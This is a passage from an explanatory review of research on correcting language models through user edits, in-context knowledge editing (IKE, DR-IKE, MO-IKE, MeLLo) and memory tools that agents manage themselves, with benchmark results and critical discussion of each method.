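Gröner and Chiou excluded many participants for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged, and their simplified methods did not include CIPHER's retrieval. Their study is therefore better evidence against relying on simulated users than against CIPHER. Gao and colleagues had also asked three people to edit CIPHER's drafts, but told them which preference to apply.

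*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found closer agreement between people and simulations. In its user study, agents with a memory got better at following preferences over several sessions. Participants could mention preferences while working with the agent, which probably gave it clearer evidence than silent edits would.

Developers can also use edits to change a model's weights. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that each edit provides a text to imitate, a comparison between a worse and a better version, and a measure of how much the user had to change. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 simulated edits of summaries, using both the imitation and the comparison. The edit distance, divided by the length of the draft, fell from 0.95 to 0.21. When the simulated user had fixed only some of the problems in each training draft, it fell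 only to 0.36, and imitation alone barely helped. They did not compare this method with CIPHER, which learned from 200 drafts, a more realistic number for one person.

### What the user must know, and what a developer can check

The designs ask for different things from users and developers:

| Design | Where the correction acts | What the user must know | What the developer must train | Check before reuse |
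|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemPrompt | reading of the request | what they meant | nothing, with the standard retriever | none |
| *Learning to repair* | finished output | what is wrong and the general rule behind it | the corrector | none |
| BeliefBank | stored answers and later prompts | nothing | nothing, but it needs a set of rules | consistency with the rules |
| TeachMe | premises of an argument | the relevant facts | a model that writes and judges arguments | immediate retry of the question |
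| CIPHER | style of the next draft | how the text should read | nothing | the user can inspect it |
| PROSE | style of the next draft | how the text should read | nothing | trial drafts and earlier texts |

CIPHER requires the least explanation from users, so it has to infer more of what they want. If a user adds a missing date to a summary, they may want dates in every summary or only in that one. Showing users the inferred preference would let them confirm or correct it, but would be less convenient. TeachMe has less to infer, but a user who doesn't know whether magnets attract copper can't correct a wrong answer about it.

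TeachMe's immediate retry checks whether a new fact fixes the current question, but not whether it causes errors on other questions. The fact about magnetic navigation was true and useful, but it led to a wrong answer about gills. Retrying earlier questions that TeachMe had answered correctly could catch some of these errors.

Users also supply false facts. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested two personal agents that had saved users' false claims in their notes. On later tasks in the same domain, the agents failed 36% and 38% of the time. Failure rates fell by about 3 percentage points when the user took the claim back in conversation, and by about 6 when the user told the agent to edit its notes. One strong instruction before the agent wrote its notes worked about as well as two rounds of editing afterwards, which is a reason to check a correction before storing it.

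*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for coding agents. It turns a correction, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing, into a rule with a defined scope. Where possible, it adds a test of whether the agent has followed the rule. Before TellOnce activates the test, a language model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope. In a separate call, a language model labels the examples without being given the intended labels. TellOnce activates the test only if the two sets of labels match and the test gives the right result on every example. If the rule is clear but no test passes, the rule serves only as guidance in the prompt.

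The tests matter because agents often ignore corrections that are already in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues measured this with six models on 19 coding tasks based on real corrections:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| no rules | 31.6% |
| past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| all the rules | 55.0% |
| relevant rules with scope and tests | 70.1% |

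Selecting the relevant rules worked no better than including all 29, so retrieval was not the main problem at this size. Adding scope and tests raised compliance by 16 points, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the clearer rules and the tests. In a later experiment with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce broke 39% of preferences on one benchmark, compared with 82% with the best competing memory system.

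*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) also found that giving an agent the right preference did not override its default behavior. Preferences about what the agent does, such as asking before it acts, were harder to satisfy than preferences about how its replies read. For corrections to an agent's actions, a test that can block an action has an advantage over a reminder in the prompt.

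## Can a prompt override a fact the model has learned?

CounterFact, the benchmark of deliberately false facts, includes an edit stating that Ivan Ivanov-Vano spoke French instead of Russian. When a frozen model reads this statement and then has to name his language, the prompt makes "French" likely, but training has already made "Russian" likely. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from its weights and the prompt together, with no separate step to decide which source to trust. The edit works if the new answer is more probable than the old one.

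### When the prompt and the weights disagree

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* tested this conflict on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The researchers kept only questions to which Llama gave a stable answer, meaning that it answered the same way before and after reading a supporting passage it had written itself. For 1,000 of these questions, they offered Llama a choice between its own answer and a different one from the dataset, and varied the text in the prompt:

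| Text in the prompt | Llama chose the new answer |
|---|---|
| none | 33.7% |
| passage supporting the new answer | 88.5% |
| passage supporting Llama's own answer | 14.0% |
| passage on an unrelated subject | 17.6% |
| passage supporting a third answer | 31.5% |

A relevant passage usually changed Llama's answer, but in about one case in nine Llama still didn't choose the answer that the passage supported. The unrelated passage made Llama more likely to keep its own answer, so a wrongly retrieved correction may change a model's behaviour even if it has nothing to do with the question. The effect of unrelated text is less certain than that of relevant text, because the share of new answers also depended on the form of the question. That share averaged between 38% and 51% across other versions of the question, which had different wording or an extra option for uncertainty.

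Text in the prompt could also override a fact that researchers had just written into the weights. After an edit with AlphaEdit, a weight editor designed to preserve the model's other knowledge, Llama chose the new answer 79.4% of the time. When the prompt contained a passage supporting the original answer, that rate fell to 5.9%.

When a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, the model sometimes gives neither answer. In a RAG experiment by Wang and colleagues, who introduced the editing method MO-IKE in a 2026 paper, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct often responded to contradictory retrieved text by saying that it could not determine the answer from the prompt.

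### Three kinds of example

The standard method for overriding facts through the prompt is in-context knowledge editing (IKE). Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* on models from GPT-2 XL to OPT-175B. Their simplest prompt stated the new fact and then asked the question. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, this made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.7% of cases. SERAC's retrieve-and-prompt baseline had done much worse with the smaller T5-large.

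However, stating the new fact also changed answers that should have stayed the same. CounterFact includes questions about neighbouring facts, which have a different subject but the same original answer. After the edit to Ivanov-Vano, for example, the model should still answer that Vladimir Smirnov spoke Russian. GPT-J favoured the original answer to such questions 83.2% of the time before the edit, but only 37.9% of the time with the new fact in the prompt.

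IKE puts worked examples before the edit to try to prevent this. Each example contains a new fact, a question and the correct answer given that fact. The prompt below, from an illustration by Zheng and colleagues, has one example of each of the three types, followed by the edit in the last row.

| Type | New fact | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | The president of the US is Biden. | The president of the US is? | Biden |
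| UPDATE | Einstein specialised in math. | Which subject did Einstein study? | math |
| RETAIN | Messi plays tennis. | Who produced Google? | Larry Page |
| the edit | Paris is the capital of Japan. | Which city is the capital of Japan? | (the model answers "Paris") |

The COPY example uses the same wording for the fact and the question, while the UPDATE example rephrases the question. In the RETAIN example, the question is unrelated to the new fact, so the new fact should not affect the answer. Together, the examples show the model how to tell from the wording whether an edit applies to a question. SERAC uses a classifier for this.

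In the main experiments, IKE used 32 examples for each edit. It chose the ones most similar to the new fact by cosine similarity and put the closest match last, next to the edit. Zheng and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning, with MEND (the weight editor in SERAC's tests) and with ROME, a weight editor that rewrites one layer. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Method | New answer to the edited question | New answer to a paraphrase | Old answer to neighbouring questions |
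|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J | fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | new fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| OPT-175B | unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| OPT-175B | new fact alone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B | IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

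The examples roughly doubled the share of neighbouring answers that stayed unchanged on GPT-J, and they almost eliminated the side effects on OPT-175B. ROME did slightly better than IKE on GPT-J, but Zheng and colleagues considered that it required too much computation to run on a model as large as OPT-175B.

Removing one type of example at a time showed what each contributes. Without UPDATE examples, success on paraphrases fell from 95.2% to 73.8%. Without RETAIN examples, only 11.5% of neighbouring answers were preserved, fewer than with no examples. The COPY and UPDATE examples always end in the new answer, so on their own they probably teach GPT-J to give that answer to any question. Removing COPY examples made little difference. Choosing examples at random instead of by similarity reduced the share of neighbouring answers preserved from 77.0% to 45.0%, which suggests that RETAIN examples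 work best when they resemble the questions they are meant to protect.

IKE also did better than ROME on other questions about the same subject. Changing the language Ivanov-Vano spoke to French, for example, shouldn't make "French" a likely answer to an unrelated question about him. Zheng and colleagues divided the new answer's probability for the edited relation by its average probability for other relations. A ratio below 1.1 means the new answer was hardly any more likely for the edited relation than for the others. This happened with 24.1% of ROME's edits and 1.7% of IKE's.

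These results overstate how firmly a prompt can override what a model knows. The scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so GPT-J could score a success without producing the new answer. GPT-J had also learned many of the original facts only weakly. Before editing, the old answer was on average only 7.4 percentage points more probable than the new one. The Llama experiment used questions with stable answers, so it is a harder test of whether text can override learned knowledge.

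The general pattern also appeared with another model and dataset. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran IKE with Llama-2-7B on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. IKE succeeded on 99.6% of edits and 99.2% of paraphrases, but scored only 64.1% on unrelated questions and 70.8% on questions about consequences of the edit.

### Training a retriever to choose the examples

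IKE uses the same number of examples for every edit and chooses them by similarity, which doesn't guarantee that they help. Too many RETAIN examples can prevent the edit, because they show the model that it should ignore the new fact. Two later methods keep the language model frozen and train a retriever to choose the examples. The training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to a reward for its results.

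The first is DR-IKE, from *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*. It picks the COPY and UPDATE examples by similarity, as IKE does, and trains the retriever only on the RETAIN examples. A small network based on BERT scores the candidates and turns the scores into probabilities. DR-IKE adds the candidates whose probability exceeds a threshold, highest first, and queries the language model after each addition. The reward is +1 if the model gives the new answer and −1 if it doesn't. If an added example turns a right answer into a wrong one, DR-IKE raises the threshold to the highest probability among the remaining candidates, so that later prompts include fewer examples.

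With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DR-IKE used an average of three RETAIN examples per edit instead of IKE's 16. Edit success rose from 76% to 89%, success on paraphrases rose from 67% to 81%, and the time per edit fell from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds. But retention, the share of neighbouring answers that were preserved, fell from 76% to 66%. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers could reach only through an API, edit success rose from 69% to 91% and retention fell from 57% to 46%.

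Retention fell because the reward depends only on whether the edit succeeds. Shortening the prompt doesn't necessarily reduce retention: keeping only the half of the RETAIN examples that the trained retriever ranked highest raised edit success with Llama to 86% and retention to 78%.

MO-IKE adds the two missing goals to the reward. In Wang and colleagues' notation,

r = R − λ_PC C_PC − λ_RR C_RR

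R is 1 if the model gives the new answer to the edited question and 0 otherwise. C_PC is a penalty of 1 if the model fails to give the new answer to a paraphrase, and C_RR is a penalty of 1 if it fails to give the old answer to a neighbouring question. Both weights, λ_PC and λ_RR, are set to 1 in the main experiments. The table shows how the two methods reward the same outcomes:

| Edited question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring question | DR-IKE reward | MO-IKE reward |
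|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | +1 | 1 |
| right | right | wrong | +1 | 0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | right | −1 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −1 | −2 |

DR-IKE's reward is at its maximum even for a prompt that damages every neighbouring fact. With both weights at 1, MO-IKE's reward is the number of right answers minus 2, so the three goals count equally. Wang and colleagues derive the reward from a constrained problem in which the retriever must keep both kinds of failure below fixed limits, but they acknowledge that fixed weights don't enforce such limits.

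MO-IKE's retriever chooses from all three types of example and can put them in any order. After each choice it reads the prompt so far, scores the remaining candidates and either adds another or stops. For each training edit, it builds eight prompts and compares their rewards using

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the eight prompts and σ is their standard deviation. If four prompts earn 1 and four earn 0, the successful ones get A = 1 and the others A = −1, and training makes the choices behind the successful prompts more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the retriever learns nothing from that edit. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the penalties help, since a reward with several parts is less likely to come out equal for every prompt.

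Averaged over five random seeds with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, the results on CounterFact were:

| Measure | DR-IKE | MO-IKE |
|---|---|---|
| edit success | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| paraphrase consistency | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| retention | 41.0% | 63.4% |

MO-IKE therefore gained 22 points of retention and 4 of edit success but did slightly worse on paraphrases. The penalties probably account for only part of the improvement. In a separate ablation, removing both penalties lowered retention by 7.7 points, so the freedom to choose and order all three types of example may also have contributed much of the gain. Raising the weight on the retention penalty to 100 did not improve retention, which suggests that the available examples limit what can be achieved, whatever the reward.

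The size of the gain over DR-IKE is also uncertain. The DR-IKE paper reports 61% retention with Llama-3.2-3B, 20 points more than Wang and colleagues measured for it. That figure comes from 100 test edits, but chance wouldn't normally produce so large a difference in a sample of that size. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. A misunderstanding of the method seems unlikely, because three researchers worked on both papers.

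Choosing examples this carefully takes longer than answering the prompt. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, MO-IKE took an average of 812 milliseconds to build a prompt, and Llama took 112 milliseconds to answer it. However, a developer can reuse the retriever with another model. A retriever trained with Llama-3.2-3B worked about as well with Mistral-7B as one trained with Mistral itself.

### What a low retention score means

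Retention in these experiments measures how often the model favours the correct old answer, not whether the edit changed its answer. If Llama already preferred the wrong answer before the edit, the question still counts as a failure. A retention of 63.4% therefore doesn't show that the edit damaged more than a third of the neighbouring answers. The figure should be compared with the unedited model's score, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

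Other models' scores give a rough idea of how unedited Llama-3.2-3B would do on CounterFact's neighbouring questions. Unedited GPT-J scored 83.2% and OPT-175B scored 86.9%. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.8% for LongCat-Flash-Lite, a much newer model. If unedited Llama-3.2-3B would score about 85%, MO-IKE lowered its score by about 22 points, which is still a serious side effect. IKE lowered OPT-175B's score by less than 2 points.

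The comparison matters even more on ZsRE, where MO-IKE's retention was only 22%. Cai and colleagues found that unedited LongCat-Flash-Lite scored 41.6% on ZsRE's unrelated questions. The scoring methods may differ, but a low score on this dataset can reflect questions the model couldn't answer even before editing.

The experiments also put the edit in front of every neighbouring question, which a correction memory with a working gate wouldn't do. If the gate wrongly lets the edit through for a share g of neighbouring questions, overall retention is

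(1 − g)R₀ + gR₁

where R₀ is retention without the edit in the prompt and R₁ is retention with it. Take R₀ as 85% and R₁ as 63%. With the error rates of SERAC's classifier on hard out-of-scope inputs, about 3% on QA-hard and 29% on fact-checking, overall retention would be about 84% or 79%. RETAIN examples and a gate therefore protect against the same error at different stages, and the examples matter most when the gate is unreliable. CounterFact's neighbouring questions are a hard case for a gate, because they ask for the same kind of fact in similar words.

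Newer models make the gate more important. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from 2025, plain IKE achieved 98.7% edit success but only 46.3% retention. MO-IKE raised retention to 53.0% and left edit success almost unchanged. A model that follows the prompt this closely rarely fails to adopt the new fact, so most of its errors come from applying it where it doesn't belong.

### Facts that follow from an edit

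An edit should leave neighbouring facts unchanged, but some other facts should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. One example gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark asks six kinds of question, four about facts that should change and two about facts that shouldn't.

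The main comparison was between ROME and a very simple prompt, which put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question and used no examples. The last column below shows how GPT-3 (in its text-davinci-003 version) scored with this prompt on edits to facts about popular subjects:

| Test | Example | GPT-3 with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| logical consequence | Prince is now Nicholas Carminowe's sibling | 31.0% |
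| a fact about the new answer | the professions of Prince's siblings | 86.1% |
| a fact that leads to the subject | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 65.6% |
| another name for the subject | the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% |
| other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% |
| other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | 83.8% |

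The prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on average with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter open model from 2022, and 29 points higher with LLaMA-7B, from 2023. The three weight editors averaged between 38% and 66% across models. Averaged over the six tests, GPT-3 scored 77.7% on popular subjects and over 80% on the benchmark's other two sets, recent facts and random facts.

These averages include only edits that worked and test questions that the model could answer beforehand. They measure how well a successful edit spreads, not how often a user would get the right answer. The questions also differed between methods because each method succeeded on different edits.

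The methods failed in different ways. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each combination of model and method. With LLaMA, 71% of the prompt's failures were replies such as "unknown", compared with 45% of ROME's. ROME more often produced a wrong or irrelevant answer. A reply of "unknown" usually harms a user less than a false one. Such replies also help explain GPT-3's low score on logical consequences, since it declined to answer 49% of a sample of those questions, compared with 28% for LLaMA. The word "imagine" in the prompt may have encouraged these replies by presenting the edit as a fiction, but the researchers didn't test other wordings.

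### Answering one step at a time

Some consequences take several steps to work out. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested these with multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining two to four facts. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, has its headquarters there. Two false edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and Beijing the location of the University of Glasgow's headquarters. The dataset lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer, so the answer should become Beijing.

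Weight editors did badly on these questions even when they had stored the individual facts. The table shows GPT-J's results, with MEMIT, an extension of ROME designed for large numbers of edits:

| Method | Could recall every fact in the chain | Answered the question directly | Answered after reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited, original answers | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| fine-tuning | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
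| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The model edited with MEMIT could produce all the facts a question required in 91.3% of cases, but it combined them into a correct answer in only 7.0%. GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions before editing, so that is a fairer standard than 100%. The scores are generous because Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and accepted a correct answer to any of them.

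Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the model frozen and keeps the edits in a memory as text. It splits the question into sub-questions and has the model answer them one at a time. After each answer, it looks for a conflicting edit in memory, and the model revises its answer if there is one. Applied to the question about WALL-E, the procedure should go like this:

| Sub-question | Tentative answer | Conflicting edit | Answer used in the next step |
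|---|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | WALL-E's creator is James Watt | James Watt |
| Who employed James Watt? | University of Glasgow | none | University of Glasgow |
| In which city is the University of Glasgow's headquarters? | Glasgow | the headquarters is in Beijing | Beijing |

The decomposition solves a retrieval problem as well as a reasoning problem. The original question doesn't mention the University of Glasgow, so a retriever comparing the whole question with the stored edits would be unlikely to find the one about its headquarters. The university's name appears only after the model has answered the second sub-question. Writing out the steps also raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, probably because each step is closer to the question whose answer ROME had edited.

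Splitting a question into steps gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets the second step wrong, the third will concern the wrong organisation and the search won't retrieve the edit about Glasgow. The search may also return an unrelated edit at the second step, which needs no correction, and the model then has to ignore it. If each of three steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 73% of the time.

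Zhong and colleagues report that MeLLo beat the methods that edit weights by a large margin and worked better with larger models such as GPT-3.5-turbo. MeLLo needs no additional training, so they could run it on models whose weights they couldn't access.

Scores on the original and corrected versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, particularly when a system had many edits in memory. Most experiments used a subset of 3,000 questions, and in the hardest setting the system received the edits for all of them at once. Some of those edits conflicted. For instance, if one question relies on the University of Glasgow being in Glasgow while another moves it to Beijing, a system that applies both edits correctly will be marked wrong on the first question. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024 and recommend using the new version.

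More recent work has improved weight editing on this benchmark. EngramEdit works on models that look up a stored vector for each short sequence of tokens they read, and it changes only those vectors. Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases to LongCat-Flash-Lite. When the model reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the next best method. When the model answered directly, EngramEdit did about as well as fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the written steps, each of which can trigger the changed vectors for the next fact. MeLLo's sub-questions help with retrieval for a similar reason.

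EngramEdit also weakens the case that edits through the prompt have fewer side effects. After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, the edited model scored 85.2% on neighbouring questions, down from 86.8% before editing. The experiments included no method that works through the prompt, so they don't show how MeLLo or IKE would do with the same model. EngramEdit also requires access to the weights and a model with this design.

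### Giving the new answer without using it

A model may also produce an edited fact in one format and fail to use it in another. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* calls this surface compliance. Under its definition, an edited model writes the new answer when asked an open question but doesn't choose it in a multiple-choice question that also offers the old one. The paper tested three recent weight editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

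| Method | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made Llama much more likely to write the new answer but only slightly more likely to choose it in a multiple-choice test. The test format can't fully explain the gap, because AlphaEdit did equally well on both tests. The paper concludes that RLEdit and UltraEdit taught Llama to imitate the target answer without replacing what it had learned. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because both tests measure Llama's output and don't directly show what its weights store.

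The finding does not cover edits made through the prompt. The paper excluded methods that keep edits in an external memory because it examined whether an editor had changed the model's own stored knowledge, and an edit through the prompt leaves that knowledge unchanged. For a correction memory, the relevant question is whether the model uses the new fact consistently while the correction is in the prompt.

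Unedited Llama chose the new answer 88.5% of the time after reading a passage that supported it, more often than Llama edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit did without a passage. The experiment did not measure how often unedited Llama would write the new answer to an open question after reading the same passage. Without that figure, we cannot tell whether the remaining 11.5% were cases of surface compliance or cases in which the passage had no effect in either format.

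Wang and colleagues tested the "Imagine that" prompt with Llama-3.2-3B on UniEdit, a larger and more varied benchmark. The model succeeded on 81.7% of the edited questions but only 22.7% of the paraphrases, and they concluded that it was parroting the prompt. With MO-IKE, its success rate fell to 51.3% on the edited questions but rose slightly to 28.3% on the paraphrases.

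## What changes when the model manages the memory itself?

MemPrompt searches its memory before every answer, attaches any correction that passes the threshold, and stores the user's feedback as written. GPT-3 makes none of these decisions, but in many newer systems the model makes them by calling tools. It can search the memory or skip the search, write its own query, choose which entries to open, and rewrite an old note after new feedback. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes Anthropic's tools that let a model create, read, update and delete memory files. Jia and colleagues treat the memory of such agents as a separate category from ordinary retrieval.

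A model with these tools can search again when a conversation changes direction. It can also fail to search at all, which MemPrompt's fixed procedure prevents. The model usually stores its own account of the feedback instead of the user's words, so an entry may contain a mistake that the user never made.

### Turning criticism into files

In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) gives a model a folder and four tools for listing, reading, writing and editing files. Before writing a text, the model lists the folder and opens any files whose names look relevant. The system uses no embeddings or similarity threshold, so the model acts as both the retriever and the gate. After receiving criticism, the model turns the specific complaint into general advice and saves it. For example, a complaint that the second paragraph lacked synesthetic language becomes a principle about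 describing colours as sounds. The system prompt asks for general filenames, such as "research_notes.txt", so that the model can recognise a useful file later.

Gallego tested this on 42 scenarios, mostly writing tasks, in five categories. Each category had grading criteria that the model couldn't see. Some were deliberately odd, such as a set that rewarded invented words and broken grammar. A second language model graded each text and wrote the feedback. The 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each did three related tasks from every category. After two rounds of feedback, they matched or beat a version that could see the criteria and, on every task, criticised and rewrote its own draft.

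In a longer run of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 out of 1 with the memory and 0.52 without memory or feedback. These averages cover only the final tasks in each category, so they are based on very few texts. Without feedback, the model also had no information that the grader rewarded broken grammar. Much of the gap therefore comes from access to the grading criteria, which one of the saved files lists with their percentage weights. A comparison with the original feedback placed directly in the prompt would have shown whether rewriting it as guidelines helped.

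The stronger argument for the method is its cost. Criticising and revising every draft typically doubles or triples the number of tokens. Suppose a draft costs 1 unit, self-critique raises this to 3, and reading the memory adds 0.2. If feedback and note-taking add another 2 units to each of the first two tasks, N tasks cost 3N with self-critique and 1.2N + 4 with the memory, so the memory is cheaper from the third task. These figures are invented, but Gallego's measurements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow the same pattern, with the memory scoring close to self-critique and costing much closer to a single draft. When a person provides the feedback, the method also takes their time.

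Choosing files by name leaves the scope of an edit unclear. Two of the sample files Gallego published apply to film reviews. One requires technical analysis of lighting and composition, and the other requires distorted descriptions and deliberate grammatical errors. A plain request for a film review fits both. The notes on the second style include the line "If this rubric exists in memory, the user WANTS this style", which would apply that style to every review. Gallego also warns that choosing by name may not work with thousands of files.

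### Verdicts and corrections at a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a model-managed memory on harder tasks and compared two kinds of feedback. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

The tasks come from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to customers and use tools. GPT-5.2 plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and then update a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the expected state. The strongest models in published results succeed about 25% of the time. Even with the essential documents already in the prompt, the best reach about 40%.

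Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent can search the policy documents but keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.
- With verdicts, the agent also has a memory, and learns after each conversation whether it succeeded.
- With corrections, the agent also receives the full list of correct actions after each failure.

The agent finds memories only by calling a search tool. The customer's first message includes a reminder to search before responding and to re-read any verified rule before taking an important action. The agent can save new memories only after the conversation ends, when it has the feedback, so it can't save a confident mistake halfway through.

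Most rules have a WHEN–THEN form, and their content depends on what the agent knows. The examples here are invented:

| Result and feedback | What the agent writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| success | the action that solved the problem | WHEN a customer wants a travel card and refuses an annual fee, THEN apply for card A |
| failure, verdict only | the action to avoid | WHEN a customer wants a travel card and refuses an annual fee, do NOT apply for card B |
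| failure, with correction | the correct action, copied exactly | WHEN a customer wants a travel card and refuses an annual fee, THEN apply for card A |

After a correction, a program checks that the agent's rule includes every important detail of the right solution, such as product names and amounts. If any are missing, it rejects the rule and prompts the agent to try again.

The memory started empty, and the agent attempted all 97 tasks once before starting on the second round. It completed four rounds in each condition. The last column below shows how often a success on one attempt led to another success on the next:

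| Model | Feedback | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Success repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | none | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large | verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

To save money, Tablan and colleagues did not test verdicts with Claude. With Mistral, verdicts added 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 7.2) and corrections added 10.6 (5.7 to 15.7). Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without a memory, it solved 5 at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. A verdict can help the agent repeat something that worked, but if the agent never finds the right action, it can record only what to avoid.

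The gains appeared after the first round, as the number of tasks Mistral solved in each round shows:

| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| verdicts | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| corrections | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Claude with corrections went from 26 tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth. The reminder to search the memory was there from the start, so it can't explain the improvement.

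Many of Mistral's new successes didn't last. The published task-by-task results show that it solved 13 of the 22 new tasks only once in four attempts, and that it failed every later attempt at seven of those 13. By the fourth round, it had either solved each of the 97 tasks or received the correct actions for it, but it still failed 74. The success rates don't show whether it skipped the search, missed the right rule or carried out the steps incorrectly.

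The memory may also have made Mistral worse at some tasks it could already do. With corrections, Mistral never solved 3 of the 13 tasks it had solved without a memory. Tablan and colleagues think this could be due to chance, which is plausible because Mistral had solved two of the three only once.

### Reading another model's memory

Since the rules are ordinary text, another model can read them. Tablan and colleagues froze the memories that Mistral and Claude had built from corrections and gave each model the other's memory. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4%. Mistral's notes helped Claude, the stronger model, but less than Claude's own notes had.

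Mistral solved more tasks with Claude's memory than the 24% it solved with its own in the fourth round, when its own memory was fullest. Tablan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions of transfer to coverage, because Claude had solved 49 of the tasks that Mistral couldn't do alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Claude couldn't. But both models had received the correct actions for the tasks they failed, so Claude may also have written rules that were easier to find and follow.

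Such transfers don't always help. In MemCollab, an earlier study that Tablan and colleagues cite, a model using another model's memory could perform worse than it did with no memory. MemCollab attributes this to the memory containing the habits of the model that wrote it as well as facts about the task.

### Did the agent learn, or look up the answers?

The agent sees the same 97 tasks four times, so the memory might simply contain the answers. Tablan and colleagues give two main arguments against this. The simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before it can apply a rule. They also argue that the rules must be fairly general, because the same rules helped a different model.

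The first reply is partly convincing because Mistral still failed many tasks in the fourth round, which shows that having the answer in memory was not enough. The second reply is weak because both models faced the same 97 tasks, and a list of answers would help any model on those tasks. After a failure, the agent also had to copy the correct actions exactly into its rules, so the THEN clause is in effect a stored answer.

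Success in the first round is a better test of general learning. By the time the agent reached its last few tasks, the memory contained lessons from most of the others. If those lessons were general, the agent should have done better on tasks it had not yet seen. But with corrections, Mistral solved only three more tasks in the first round than it did without a memory (9 compared with 6), and Claude solved only four more (26 compared with 22). Tablan and colleagues conclude that lessons from one task had little effect on others, and suggest that the tasks are too independent of each other. If so, this benchmark can't show whether the agent learns anything general.

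They also regard occasional misuse of a rule as evidence against caching, since a cached answer should have no effect on a task it doesn't match. This is true only if the cache requires an exact match, because one that matches by similarity can also retrieve the wrong entry, as when MemPrompt's retriever confuses "what is like" with "what is unlike".

The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an agent can save a correction and sometimes use it when nearly the same situation comes up again. MemPrompt does this for questions about words, but doing it in a long conversation with tools and a database is much harder.

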